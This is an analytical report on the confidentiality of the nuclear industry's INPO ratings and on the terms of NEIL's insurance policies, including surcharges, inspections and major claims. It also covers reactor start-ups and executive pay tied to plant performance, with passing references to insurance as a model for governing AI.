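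Since a 1974 case called *National Parks*, courts had treated such information as confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get the information in the future or cause substantial harm to the provider's competitive position. The NRC had trouble meeting this test because it conceded that it could force utilities to hand the reports over. A district judge sided with the NRC twice, and each time an appeals panel sent the case back. In 1991 the panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

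That testimony would have tested the central claim in the argument for secrecy, but the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and changed the rule. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the court held by seven votes to four that information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its event reports, so the NRC could withhold them without showing that release would cause harm. The majority thought it was common sense that people would stop cooperating if the government betrayed their confidences.

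Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in her dissent that a provider could now make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and no court would review whether the custom was reasonable. Critical Mass alleged that the NRC had planned to make utilities report much more, but dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public.

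The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1993, but replaced the underlying test in 2019. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a newspaper had asked how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Court ruled against the newspaper six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It rejected the *National Parks* requirement that disclosure cause substantial competitive harm, and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* says the Court left open whether that assurance is necessary.

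INPO's position is stronger as a result. Its reports meet both conditions, because INPO keeps them private and the NRC has promised its "best efforts" to protect them. Before 2019, the stricter *National Parks* test still applied to compulsory submissions, so critics could hope that the reports would become public if the NRC one day demanded them. Now even reports that the NRC demanded could stay secret, if it promised to protect them. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted a possible benefit, that companies might share more with the government.

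The NRC applied the exemption within months. Someone had asked for a document about backup power, and the agency found an INPO event report with the same name. The report's number, 56-81, suggests that it dated from 1981. The NRC asked INPO for its views, INPO replied that such reports were confidential, and the NRC withheld its INPO records in full (NRC, 2019).

### Investors

An investor who wants to know how well a company runs its reactors has to use information other than INPO's ratings. According to the GAO, credit rating agencies consider how much of its possible output a plant produces, among other things. The NRC's public assessments still hardly distinguish between plants. In June 2025, 91 of 94 reactors were in the first column and the other three were in the second. For 2025 as a whole, the NRC put five of 95 in the second column (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of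 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category*). Investors would probably learn more from INPO's grades.

US securities law treats information as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the information concerns an event that might happen, courts weigh how likely the event is against how large its effect would be.

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant runs at 90 percent of capacity and sells electricity for $55 per megawatt-hour that costs $15 to produce. It earns about $315 million a year above its running costs. If a poor grade means the chance of a year-long shutdown has risen from 1 percent to 5 percent, the expected loss rises by about $13 million, not counting repairs. Few shareholders would care at a utility with $2 billion in annual profit, where this is less than 1 percent. But the same grade could easily be material to a company that owns only this plant.

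Whether a rating is material also depends on the kind of market. The GAO counts 55 of the 94 reactors in markets where regulators set prices, and owners there can often pass approved costs on to customers. Shareholders are more exposed at the 30 reactors in competitive markets. A grade of 5 is the most likely to be material in any market, because it also affects the plant's insurance.

A company can generally keep even a material grade private unless a specific rule requires disclosure or its silence would make its other statements misleading. But an executive who learns at INPO's annual meeting that a competitor's plant has a 5, and then sells that competitor's shares, could be breaking insider trading law.

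The public has so far seen mostly INPO's reports, not its ratings. Besides the leaked documents, the NRC's public library includes INPO's 1982 evaluation of the Browns Ferry plant and its 1983 evaluation of the Hatch plant, which the NRC listed in response to a freedom-of-information request. Some utilities also reveal INPO measures when they explain executive bonuses to shareholders.

At least one grade seems to have become public through a job advertisement. A post in *INPO Rating* (2011), a thread on a forum for nuclear workers, quotes an advertisement that called the Monticello plant in Minnesota "an INPO 1". This is weak evidence, but a company does have a reason to advertise a 1 and not a 4. If every company with a 1 advertised it, investors could conclude that the others had worse grades. As long as most companies keep even their good grades private, investors can infer very little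 from silence.

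## What NEIL's policies say about INPO

NEIL's contracts with its members are private, but several are on the public record. Owners must report their property insurance to the NRC every year, and the company that runs the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, has attached copies of its policies to its reports. The most recent of these policies began on April 1, 2014. It comes from *Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015), a letter the company sent to correct an earlier one that had the wrong year's policies attached.

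Under this policy, a grade of 5 from INPO raises the plant's premium. A suspension from INPO can end the policy, but only if NEIL does not hear about the suspension in time. NEIL also inspects the plant and can charge the operator for breaching NEIL's standards, regardless of the plant's INPO grade.

Three earlier policies help show how these terms developed. They come from *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Wilson, 2002) and two later letters with the same title (Hyde, 2007; Clark, 2014). In the table, a "call" is NEIL's demand for a retrospective premium, and the multiple is the number of annual premiums it can demand.

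| Policy began | Most NEIL would pay for one accident | Annual premium | Multiple | Largest possible call | Surcharges for breaching NEIL's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | $500 million | $1,323,600 | 5 | $6,618,000 | No |
| October 2006 | $500 million | $1,963,000 | 10 | $19,630,000 | No |
| April 2013 | $500 million | $3,254,500 | 10 | $32,545,000 | Yes |
| April 2014 | $1.5 billion | $4,785,000 | 10 | $47,850,000 | Yes |

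These figures are for the plant's main policy. The plant also had additional cover from NEIL, and its total cover stayed at $2.75 billion throughout. The main policy's premium therefore jumped in 2014 partly because cover moved into it from other policies. An outsider could not work out the plant's INPO grade from these premiums, because too many other things changed.

### A grade of 5

If INPO puts the plant in "category Number Five", the operator must notify NEIL within seven days of hearing about it. NEIL can then demand an additional premium, which the operator must pay within 20 business days. NEIL can do this based on INPO's decision alone, and the clause does not let the operator avoid the charge by arguing that INPO was too harsh.

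The deadline suggests that NEIL does not count on learning the grade from INPO, even though it was receiving INPO's evaluation reports in 1991.

The notice and the payment are a "condition precedent" to NEIL's obligations, meaning that NEIL does not have to pay claims unless the operator has done both. Suppose an operator does not tell NEIL about a rating of 5, to save $1 million in extra premium, and a fire then does $300 million of damage. NEIL could argue that it owes nothing. It could also rely on a separate clause that releases it from paying if the operator has willfully concealed an important fact about the insurance.

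If an operator reports damage late, NEIL can refuse the claim only if it shows that the delay hurt its ability to investigate. The clause on an INPO rating of 5 has no such limit. Arbitrators might still hesitate to take away $1.5 billion of cover because of a late letter, since the policy requires them to be fair to both sides.

The size of the additional premium is not public. NEIL presumably sets it in its rating manual, which it uses to calculate premiums and can revise with its board's approval, but the company did not attach the manual to its letters. The charge could be 5 percent of the premium, 100 percent, or a fixed sum. The policy does not specify how long the charge lasts. An operator that corrects a breach of NEIL's own standards gets part of its surcharge back, but there is no similar provision for a plant that INPO upgrades from a 5 to a 4.

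NEIL may never have collected the charge. The clause has had essentially the same wording since at least 2001, and INPO said in 2007 that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

The 2014 policy includes no discount for an INPO grade of 1 or 2 and no penalty for a 3 or 4. NEIL's rating manual might include a discount for good grades, which would be consistent with the relationship Gudgel found between premiums and safety measures. But premiums could follow safety without any reference to INPO, and there is no public evidence that NEIL gives such a discount.

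The utilities agreed to these terms as a group, and according to the policy, their representatives drew them up. An operator that disagrees with NEIL can insist on a non-binding review by a panel, normally five employees of other NEIL members. If that doesn't settle the dispute, it goes to arbitration in New York. The proceedings are confidential, although other members can read the decision once NEIL has removed any proprietary information. A dispute over a surcharge would therefore probably stay within the industry, as the grade does.

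### How a surcharge affects a call

A surcharge could also raise what the plant owes after an accident somewhere else. Members must pay a call within 20 business days, and the policy divides the bill in proportion to their premiums:

member's payment = total call × (member's premium + its surcharges) ÷ (all members' premiums + their surcharges)

The only real figure in the following example is South Texas's 2014 premium of $4,785,000. Assume NEIL's members pay $200 million in total premiums, NEIL adds a 20 percent surcharge only to South Texas's premium, and it later calls for $1 billion.

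| | No surcharge | 20% surcharge (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| South Texas's premium | $4,785,000 | $5,742,000 |
| All members' premiums (assumed) | $200,000,000 | $200,957,000 |
| South Texas's share | 2.39% | 2.86% |
| South Texas's payment toward a $1 billion call (assumed) | $23.9 million | $28.6 million |

The surcharge costs $957,000 a year. It also adds about $4.6 million to the plant's share of the call and reduces the other members' combined share by the same amount.

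NEIL has never made a call, so the $4.6 million matters less than it seems to. If the chance of a $1 billion call were 1 percent a year, which is another assumption, the expected cost would be about $46,000 a year, roughly a twentieth of the surcharge.

A call of that size would also require losses well beyond any NEIL has experienced. *Review of Nuclear Property, Liability and Accidental Outage Insurance* (Blatchford, 2024), a briefing for the board of the Nebraska Public Power District, lists NEIL's ten largest claims. The largest, for $835 million, came after the concrete of the containment building at Florida's Crystal River plant separated into layers in 2009, and NEIL paid it without a call.

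South Texas can owe at most $47.85 million in calls under this policy, which is ten times its premium without any surcharge. A surcharge during the year does not raise this limit. Under the same assumptions, the plant with the surcharge would reach the limit at a total call of about $1.67 billion, and would pay about $7.8 million more than it would have without the surcharge. The difference shrinks for larger calls and disappears at $2 billion, the largest possible call, when the plant would owe the full $47.85 million either way.

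The example clearly applies to a surcharge for breaching NEIL's own standards, but less clearly to the charge for a 5. The formula counts the premium plus any "Additional Premium", which the policy defines as the surcharges for breaching NEIL's standards. The clause on a 5 uses "additional Premium", with a small "a". Read literally, the definition excludes the charge for a 5, so the plant's share of the call stays at $23.9 million.

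The other members could argue that the charge for a 5 is a higher premium, which the formula already includes. If the dispute went to arbitration, the arbitrators would have to consider how NEIL had applied the clause before, but NEIL may never have needed to apply it.

### Losing INPO membership

INPO expected in 2007 that a suspended member would have trouble getting insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) makes the stronger claim that NEIL requires its members to join INPO. Trout draws on the nuclear industry's experience to argue that AI developers should have to carry insurance against catastrophes.

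The policy itself is less strict. It ends automatically only if INPO suspends or cancels the membership of the insured company or the plant's operator, and the insured company then fails to notify NEIL within five business days. Even then, the policy continues if NEIL hears about the suspension or cancellation from someone else in that time. The company must send its notice by fax, mail or courier, and if it does so in time, it keeps its insurance at least temporarily.

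The clause also covers only suspensions and cancellations by INPO. A utility that resigned from INPO would not lose its insurance under this wording.

The clause probably exists so that NEIL learns of a suspension and can decide what to do. NEIL's board can cancel any policy on 60 days' written notice, and the policy does not require it to give a reason. NEIL could also let the policy expire. The 2006 policy renewed automatically each year unless one side gave three months' notice, but the 2014 policy ends after a year.

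The board's decision is hard to predict. If it kept insuring the plant, the other members would remain exposed to losses at a plant that INPO had given up on. If it canceled, the plant could have no money for a cleanup when an accident seemed more likely. The board might use the 60 days to press the utility to settle its differences with INPO.

A utility that lost its NEIL policy would have few alternatives. The Nebraska utility buys part of its property insurance from a European mutual, but according to Blatchford that coverage is limited to $40 million, far less than the $1.06 billion that federal rules normally require. A utility whose policy was canceled could also still have to help pay for other members' accidents. It would remain liable for calls for that policy year, which NEIL can make for up to six years after the year ends.

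A stricter membership rule could be in NEIL's bye-laws. Each company that buys a policy becomes a member of NEIL and agrees to follow the bye-laws, which are legally part of the policy. The company's letters to the NRC attach only policies, so they don't show whether the bye-laws contain such a rule. Trout's evidence for the claim is second-hand, taken from John Gudgel's 2022 doctoral dissertation on insurance as a private regulator.

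NEIL probably requires its members to belong to INPO. It would make little sense for the policy to end automatically over an unreported suspension if NEIL insured companies that had never joined. But even if companies must join INPO to get insurance, they don't necessarily lose it as soon as INPO suspends them, and the policy's wording suggests that they don't.

The rule has had little chance to be tested, because every plant operator belongs to INPO and, as of 2007, INPO had never suspended one.

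### NEIL's own inspections

Much more of the policy is about NEIL's own inspections than about INPO. It allows NEIL to evaluate the plant at any reasonable time. AM Best reports that NEIL has a specialized loss prevention department, supported by nuclear engineers on staff and on contract.

NEIL's largest claims help explain why it wants its own inspections. Five of the ten largest involved failed turbines or generators, including a $62 million claim for a generator at South Texas in 2011. Two more involved hurricane damage, and none involved a meltdown. INPO also looks at equipment, but its grade covers the whole plant, and an insurer with this history would want to know about the turbine in particular.

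NEIL's loss control standards contain what the policy calls "SHALL" requirements, the minimum a plant must meet for NEIL to insure its property. If NEIL finds a breach, it can raise the premium or deductible by amounts taken from its rating manual, or suspend cover for the property involved.

In this example for South Texas, the fault and the amounts are invented. On October 1, NEIL writes to the operator about a defective sprinkler system. It adds a surcharge of $365,000 a year and raises the deductible from $2.5 million to $10 million, both starting November 1. The policy year then has 151 days left, so the operator owes about $151,000, due by November 10. If it still hasn't fixed the sprinklers when the policy renews in April, it owes the full $365,000 for the next year. Once NEIL lifts the surcharge, the operator gets a refund for the rest of that year.

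The operator could instead ask for a variance, which is permission to depart from the standard. Asking postpones the charges, but if a fire breaks out in December and NEIL refuses the variance in January, the $10 million deductible applies to that fire.

The operator can also decline to comply and give up the cover. This probably explains why the 2014 policy excludes fire damage to combustible trailers and sheds that do not meet NEIL's requirements. It also excludes fire damage to ten other structures, including a paint building and a microwave tower. The 2006 list included an abandoned barn. Giving up cover is reasonable for a shed, which may cost less to replace than to protect, but would be very risky for a turbine.

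NEIL can act faster if it discovers a dangerous condition. It can ask the operator to take the equipment out of service or fix the problem at once. If the operator refuses, NEIL can immediately suspend cover for the equipment. It would then pay for damage only if the operator could show that the damage had nothing to do with the refusal.

NEIL can also suspend cover immediately if the NRC suspends a reactor's license or orders it to shut down, as it did with Peach Bottom in 1987. A 5 from INPO does not allow immediate suspension, although NEIL's board could still cancel the policy on 60 days' notice.

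NEIL had fewer options under the 2001 and 2006 policies. It could inspect the plant and ask the operator to correct problems, including unqualified staff and poor maintenance practices. If the operator refused, NEIL could suspend cover for any accident that resulted, but it could not impose a surcharge or raise the deductible. Suspension is a severe penalty, so operators may not believe that NEIL would impose it for a minor fault. The later surcharges gave NEIL a milder penalty that it could use more readily. NEIL also made suspensions harder for operators to contest. Under the 2014 policy, a suspension applies to any damage that the operator could have avoided or reduced by complying, unless the operator can prove that the damage was unrelated.

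NEIL can also reduce its risk by covering less. By 2013 it had limited its payment to $50 million for damage connected with certain large projects, such as replacing a steam generator. The damage at Crystal River had appeared during such a project. NEIL may have introduced the limit in response to that claim, though the policies contain no explanation. Such a limit encourages owners to be careful because they bear more of the loss, and NEIL does not have to judge how well they manage the project.

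Trout points out that giving safety advice can expose an insurer to lawsuits, which might discourage it from giving any. NEIL's policy addresses this risk with a disclaimer that NEIL inspects only for insurance purposes, does not guarantee that the plant is safe and takes no responsibility for correcting any problems it finds. The operator therefore remains responsible for safety even after NEIL inspects the plant.

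### Whether the INPO clauses still apply

The 2014 policy is more than twelve years old, and it is unclear whether NEIL's current policies contain the same INPO clauses. Owners still report their property insurance. For example, the NRC's *Callaway Plant, Unit 1* (2025) is a public listing for a report from a Missouri plant.

The multiple was still 10 in June 2026, but the deductible may have risen. The Nebraska utility's deductible with NEIL was $5 million in 2024, twice that of South Texas ten years earlier, though this could also be because the two plants differ.

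Between 2006 and 2014, NEIL rewrote its inspection rules and tripled the main policy's limit, but kept the wording of both INPO clauses almost unchanged. This is modest evidence that the clauses are still in its policies. But if INPO's four newer engagement categories have replaced the grades from 1 to 5, no plant can receive a 5, and the surcharge clause would have no effect until NEIL rewrote it.

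## How much force the insurance link has

NEIL's INPO clauses matter only if they change how operators run their plants. The price of insurance probably has little effect on that, because it is small compared with what an operator already loses when a reactor stops. Losing insurance altogether would hurt an operator much more, but there is no known case of an insurer canceling a plant's policy over INPO's judgment.

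*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper in favor of insuring AI systems, says that INPO's inspections, with NEIL's backing and premium discounts, greatly improved nuclear safety culture and sharply reduced serious accidents. But NEIL's 2014 policy contains no discount for a good INPO grade. A NEIL requirement also cannot be why the utilities first joined INPO, since they all joined in 1979 and NEIL dates from 1980.

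### The premium and the cost of an outage

The table compares several costs with the earnings of the 1,000-megawatt reactor from the earlier example, which makes about $315 million a year above its running costs, or $864,000 a day.

| Cost | Amount | Days of the reactor's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% surcharge on South Texas's main 2014 premium (assumed rate) | $957,000 | 1 |
| ANI's average liability premium per site, 2025 | $1.5 million | 2 |
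| South Texas's main 2014 premium | $4.8 million | 6 |
| Recovery from a simple emergency shutdown | $10 million | 12 |
| Lost earnings from a year-long outage | $315 million | 365 |
| Repairs to Crystal River, lowest estimate | $1 billion | 1,160 |
| Repairs to Crystal River, highest estimate | $3.4 billion | 3,940 |

South Texas has two reactors, so its premium is an even smaller share of its earnings than the table suggests. If NEIL doubled that premium after a grade of 5, the extra $4.8 million would be less than half of what one simple shutdown costs. A plant that deserves a 5 probably already faces shutdowns, and an operator who tolerates those is unlikely to change how it runs the plant because of the surcharge.

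ANI's liability premium gives an operator even less reason to change. The NRC puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million. A 20 percent surcharge on the $1.5 million average for all sites would cost about as much as eight hours of lost output. Seth Breitmaier, an engineering director at ANI, said on the insurance broker WTW's podcast *The Atomic Effect* (2026) that about 75 percent of each premium goes into a reserve fund. After ten years, ANI refunds a portion that depends on the whole industry's losses, so a careful operator gets little extra for its own record.

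Many utilities charge the premium to their customers instead of paying it out of profits. Customers of Florida's Crystal River plant paid about $70 million for its NEIL premiums through their electricity rates, according to the *Intervenors' Joint Brief* (2013), filed by the Florida Office of Public Counsel, a state office, and groups of business customers. A surcharge passed on this way costs shareholders nothing, but a state regulator could refuse to allow it if the utility's own bad management caused the surcharge.

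Premiums may influence managers more than this arithmetic suggests. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that overconfident managers underestimate rare disasters, and that insurers estimate them better because they see many such risks. Managers who dismiss the risk still have to pay the premium. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also cites a US study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than others and became 30 percent safer still. But an insurance discount is a tiny part of the cost of running a reactor, a much smaller share than for a car.

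Avoiding shutdowns gives operators a reason, apart from insurance, to follow INPO's advice. Camacho describes MIT research that modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Preventing one shutdown every two years would be worth about $5 million a year to a plant, roughly as much as South Texas's whole main premium.

### Losing cover

Suppose that losing its insurance would shut down the example reactor for a year. If the owner thought a suspension from INPO had a 2 percent chance of causing this, the expected loss would be $6.3 million, more than a doubled premium would cost. The threat of losing eligibility is therefore a stronger incentive than the price of insurance, even if the owner considers that threat remote.

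The threat is weaker than it first appears, because NEIL's policy doesn't end automatically if the owner reports the suspension in time, and the federal rule on property insurance requires only reasonable steps to restore missing cover. Liability insurance is more clearly a condition of running a reactor. According to the eCFR, the federal rules on it apply to everyone who holds or applies for a license to operate a reactor. Only ANI sells the first layer of this insurance, but while NEIL has written INPO clauses, ANI is not known to make INPO membership a condition of its policies.

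The absence of cancellations proves little, because a threat can work without being carried out. It matters more that INPO's other forms of pressure tend to act first. Trout reports that before the top executives at Peach Bottom lost their jobs, INPO took the unusual step of sharing its unheeded warnings with the NRC as well as the board. Trout gives insurance no role in that account. NEIL's clause may still help INPO by making its last resort more frightening, which may lead executives to settle disputes sooner.

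### Whether insurers can tell plants apart

An insurer can't reward careful operators unless it can recognize them. ANI's engineers inspect each insured site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, a score that can add a surcharge to the site's premium. Trout reports that the score correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index from INPO, presumably the performance index and not the grade.

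The evidence comes from John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), which concludes that insurance can improve safety at firms that use new technologies. Trout's summary gives neither the number of sites nor the strength of the correlation. INPO's index would account for 81 percent of the variation in ANI's scores if the correlation were 0.9, but only 9 percent if it were 0.3, in which case ANI would often surcharge plants that scored well on INPO's index.

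ANI's engineers concentrate on what could lead to a claim from the public or contract workers. Breitmaier lists radioactive releases, groundwater, fire protection, waste, shipping, emergency response and workers' radiation exposure. These areas overlap only partly with what goes into INPO's index, so a correlation would suggest that plants run carelessly in one area tend to be run carelessly in others. An insurer could then learn something about a whole plant from the parts it inspects.

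But the measures are not independent. According to Breitmaier, ANI follows the NRC's evaluations of new plants and looks at INPO's work when it is available, and ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO. If ANI's engineers give a plant a poor score because they read the NRC's criticism of it, the score will agree with the NRC even if the engineers found nothing themselves. ANI also wants to be able to defend itself against claims, so a site could earn a better score by keeping better records without becoming any safer.

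Even a strong correlation would not show that premiums make plants safer. If the managers of ten plants never looked at the insurance bill, and the insurer's engineers correctly surcharged the five that were badly run, premiums would match safety perfectly without having affected it. Gudgel's later comparison of premiums with safety measures has the same problem.

A better test would be a change in insurance terms unrelated to the condition of the plants. NEIL made such a change when it introduced surcharges for breaches of its standards, sometime between its 2006 and 2013 policies. If operators then began to fix breaches faster, and fixed those with the largest surcharges fastest, that would be good evidence that the price of insurance affects how they behave. NEIL presumably has the records to check this.

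There is better evidence that insurers can judge the industry as a whole. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backward from premiums to the accident rate they implied, about one serious accident in 400 years of reactor operation. The best-known government estimate at the time was one in 20,000. A 1992 NRC study of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. The insurers' accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, when US reactors had run for only several hundred years in total and had already had one core melt. It also shows only that insurers estimated the average well, which they could do while charging the best and worst plants the same. ANI's members are also not confident enough to offer much more cover, and its maximum has barely grown since 1957 after inflation.

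### Crystal River and San Onofre

NEIL's largest claim began in 2009, when Progress Energy Florida was spending more than $500 million to replace the steam generators at Crystal River so that the plant could run until 2036. To remove the old generators, it had to cut an opening in the concrete containment building. The Florida Office of Public Counsel says that other utilities had done this eleven times without lasting damage, but that none of them had managed the project themselves, as Progress did.

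On October 2, 2009, while workers were loosening the steel tendons that hold the concrete in compression, a section of the wall cracked internally. NEIL accepted the claim and began paying for repairs and replacement electricity. In March 2011, another section cracked as workers were tightening the tendons again, and NEIL stopped paying that May. Insurance Journal (2013) gives repair estimates from $1 billion to $3.4 billion. Duke Energy, which had since bought Progress, decided to close the plant. After mediation, NEIL agreed to add $530 million to the $305 million it had already paid, according to Duke Energy's *Crystal River Nuclear Plant to be Retired* (2013).

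INPO's grade for the plant at the time is not public, so it is unclear whether INPO foresaw the problem. The performance index could hardly have reflected the risk, because it measures how a plant runs and not how well its owner plans a construction job. There is also no public sign that NEIL's premiums reflected it. The warning signs were in the project itself, so an insurer would have had to read the plans, notice that the owner was managing the work without an experienced contractor in charge, and object before work on the tendons began.

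At San Onofre in California, the new steam generators failed. Southern California Edison (2015), the majority owner, announced that NEIL would pay the owners $400 million for the resulting outages. INPO grades operators, but this equipment came from a supplier, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. A good operator might have questioned the design, but an evaluation team could easily miss such a defect until the generators were running.

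The payouts covered only part of the losses. Florida's customer advocates expected that replacing Crystal River's electricity through 2036 would cost more than $5 billion. At San Onofre, a settlement assigned $1.4 billion of the closure costs to the utilities and $3.3 billion to their customers, according to Utility Dive. NEIL's $400 million payout was less than a tenth of that $4.7 billion total.

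Customers therefore absorbed far more of San Onofre's losses than NEIL did. They also received 95 percent of the insurance money after legal costs. Duke passed its entire $835 million insurance payout to customers and, according to Power Magazine's *Duke Energy Settlement with Consumer Advocates Affects Nuclear, Coal Plants*, wrote off $295 million. State regulators who let a utility recover its losses through electricity rates create moral hazard of their own, which NEIL can't remove by changing its premiums.

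Crystal River may also have led to an executive's dismissal. Within hours of the merger in July 2012, Duke's board removed the head of Progress, who was supposed to lead the combined company. The customer advocates say the debate that followed focused heavily on the plant. Executives who believe that a failed project can end their careers have a stronger personal reason to be careful than a surcharge gives them.

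### Paying for one another's losses

The usual reply to worries about moral hazard is that NEIL is a mutual. Trout finds that mutuals are particularly good at limiting moral hazard. They can also spend money on prevention without worrying that a competing insurer will benefit. Trout adds that an insurer facing a few enormous losses has to study the risk in advance instead of waiting for accident statistics.

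Crystal River shows roughly how much members pay for one another's accidents. Spread evenly over the 104 reactors then in the country, the $835 million payout comes to about $8 million per reactor, though the true shares would have depended on each member's premiums and on how much reinsurers paid. At that rate, a company with ten reactors would have paid about $80 million for another company's construction project, which is reason enough to want NEIL to inspect such projects. The owner of the failing plant has much less reason to care, as in the invented example of ten owners.

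Shared ownership can also affect how hard a member presses its claim. Duke had 11 other reactors insured with NEIL, and the Florida Office of Public Counsel argued that a larger payout could have raised the premiums on those reactors. The office calculated that Duke had accepted only $202 million for the damage that permanently closed the plant, under a policy with a $2.25 billion limit. Duke said the mediator's proposal was best for its customers and shareholders. The office later settled with Duke and accepted the mediator's terms, so there was probably never a ruling on its accusation.

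The terms at San Onofre show how such a conflict could arise. Sempra, the parent of one of the plant's owners, disclosed that its utility would keep 5 percent of any NEIL money after legal costs. On those terms, a member that funded 10 percent of NEIL would gain 5 cents from each extra dollar NEIL paid out and lose 10 cents as a part-owner of NEIL, unless it could pass that loss on to customers. A member that expects to settle for less has more reason to avoid an accident, but if one happens, its customers are left with a larger bill.

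Members can share losses only if they can pay their part when it is due. The GAO reported in 2004 that ANI wanted extra protection when a plant's owner was a limited liability company, which can go bankrupt without bankrupting its parent company. ANI required a letter in which a parent or affiliate with enough assets promised to pay the retrospective premium if the owner did not.

### The reactor start-ups of 2026

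Every licensed operator has always belonged to INPO, so there are no established US plants outside it for comparison. The new reactor companies come closer to being a comparison group. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine in a Department of Energy pilot program, Natura Resources, was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. The INPO program is open to reactor designers and is separate from full membership.

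Camacho asked all nine about their plans. Oklo hoped to join the supplier program as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programs. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. INPO admitted TerraPower in July, but it was already in the supplier program and was not one of the nine.

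The pilot companies don't currently need ANI. Breitmaier told WTW that ANI does not insure reactors operating under the Department of Energy's authority, because the government provides their financial protection. So the companies that least need private nuclear insurance have mostly stayed out of INPO, as one would expect if insurance were pushing operators to join.

Their answers suggest other reasons, though. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors, and that INPO's model would need to be adapted carefully. Many of the new companies are years from producing electricity, so INPO can't yet help them avoid shutdowns. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor companies and begun talks with another five, which suggests that interest grows as a project gets closer to operating, whether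 or not an insurer encourages it.

Insurance will matter more when a pilot company applies for an NRC license to sell power. ANI would then examine the site's history, the local population, the technology and the company's plans for handling radioactive material. It would hold the license holder responsible for fixing any problems, whoever owned or ran the plant. ANI usually starts with a $1 million policy during construction, which it can issue before all the plant's safety programs are ready. It expects newcomers to adopt the existing industry's safety culture. Breitmaier said ANI reviews INPO's evaluations when they exist, but did not describe them as a requirement for newcomers.

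NEIL's requirements could be harder for a start-up to meet. AM Best says NEIL requires collateral from companies without an investment-grade credit rating, and few young companies have one, so most would have to put up collateral. A company paying an annual premium of $2 million could owe up to $20 million after an accident at another company's plant. A start-up would also have to meet NEIL's loss control standards and probably join INPO.

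Owners of small reactors may be able to get their required insurance without NEIL. Under the NRC's newer Part 53 rules, an owner can base the required property insurance on the estimated cost of cleaning up its own plant. If that estimate were $30 million, the European mutual that sells a Nebraska utility $40 million of cover might be able to provide all of it, and the plant could then run without meeting NEIL's conditions.

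The NRC plans fewer inspections at power plants, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. A new company that stayed outside INPO would get fewer inspections without the peer reviews that helped justify them. If it obtained an NRC license and bought full insurance anyway, that would be strong evidence that insurers don't enforce membership. If it joined INPO just before buying its policies, insurance would be a likely reason, although the NRC or the company's customers might have demanded membership too.

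## Executive bonuses tied to INPO measures

Companies pay NEIL's surcharges and often pass them on to customers. A bonus goes to an executive personally, so tying it to a plant's INPO results could influence that executive more than a much larger insurance bill would. The link between bonuses and INPO results is also easier to check, because US listed companies must explain executive pay to shareholders in a yearly filing called a proxy statement.

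Three plant owners have a nuclear measure in their current pay plans, but none of these measures is INPO's plant rating. PG&E's *2026 Joint Proxy Statement* (2026) describes what is almost certainly INPO's performance index. Xcel Energy's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes an index from WANO, the international body that also reviews US plants. DTE Energy's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a measure of lost output.

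### Three current plans

PG&E and DTE include the nuclear measure in their annual bonus plans. Each measure in these plans pays nothing below a threshold, the planned amount at a target, and double that amount at a maximum. The table shows the 2025 plans, the latest to have paid out.

| | PG&E | DTE Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear measure | Score on ten industry indicators | Share of output lost, apart from refueling |
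| Weight in the bonus | 5% | 10% |
| Threshold | 95.0 (pays 50%) | 1.39% (pays 25%) |
| Target | 97.5 (pays 100%) | 0.92% (pays 100%) |
| Maximum | 100.0 (pays 200%) | 0.45% (pays 200%) |
| Result for 2025 | 100.0 | 0.12% |
| Payout on this measure | 200% | 200% |
| Weight on earnings per share | 20% | 20% |
| Weight on cash flow | 10% | 20% |

PG&E calls its measure a "reliability and safety indicator". It averages the scores of the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, its California plant, on ten indicators. The nuclear industry developed these indicators and applies them to every US plant. PG&E's description matches OPG's description of the index that INPO sponsors. The indicators cover 18 to 36 months, so one bad month can affect more than one year's bonus.

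DTE's measure leaves out refueling and some unspecified "exempt activities". INPO has added a similar measure to its own indicators, but a count of lost electricity is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully anyone runs the plant. The measure has a 10 percent weight for the chief executive and most of the other top executives. It has a 5 percent weight for the president of DTE's electric utility, even though that job is presumably closer to the reactor.

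Xcel, which runs two nuclear plants in Minnesota, has no nuclear measure in its annual bonus. It added one to the share awards that executives can earn for 2025 to 2027, in a redesign meant to give high-risk operations more attention. Twenty percent of the award depends on the nuclear measure and 30 percent on growth in earnings per share. The chief executive's target was $7.7 million in shares, so the nuclear part is worth $1.54 million and the earnings part $2.31 million. Xcel will take the WANO score in December 2027 and adjust it for NRC oversight results. It can then raise or lower the whole award by up to 30 percent, depending on how its shareholders' returns compare with those at similar companies.

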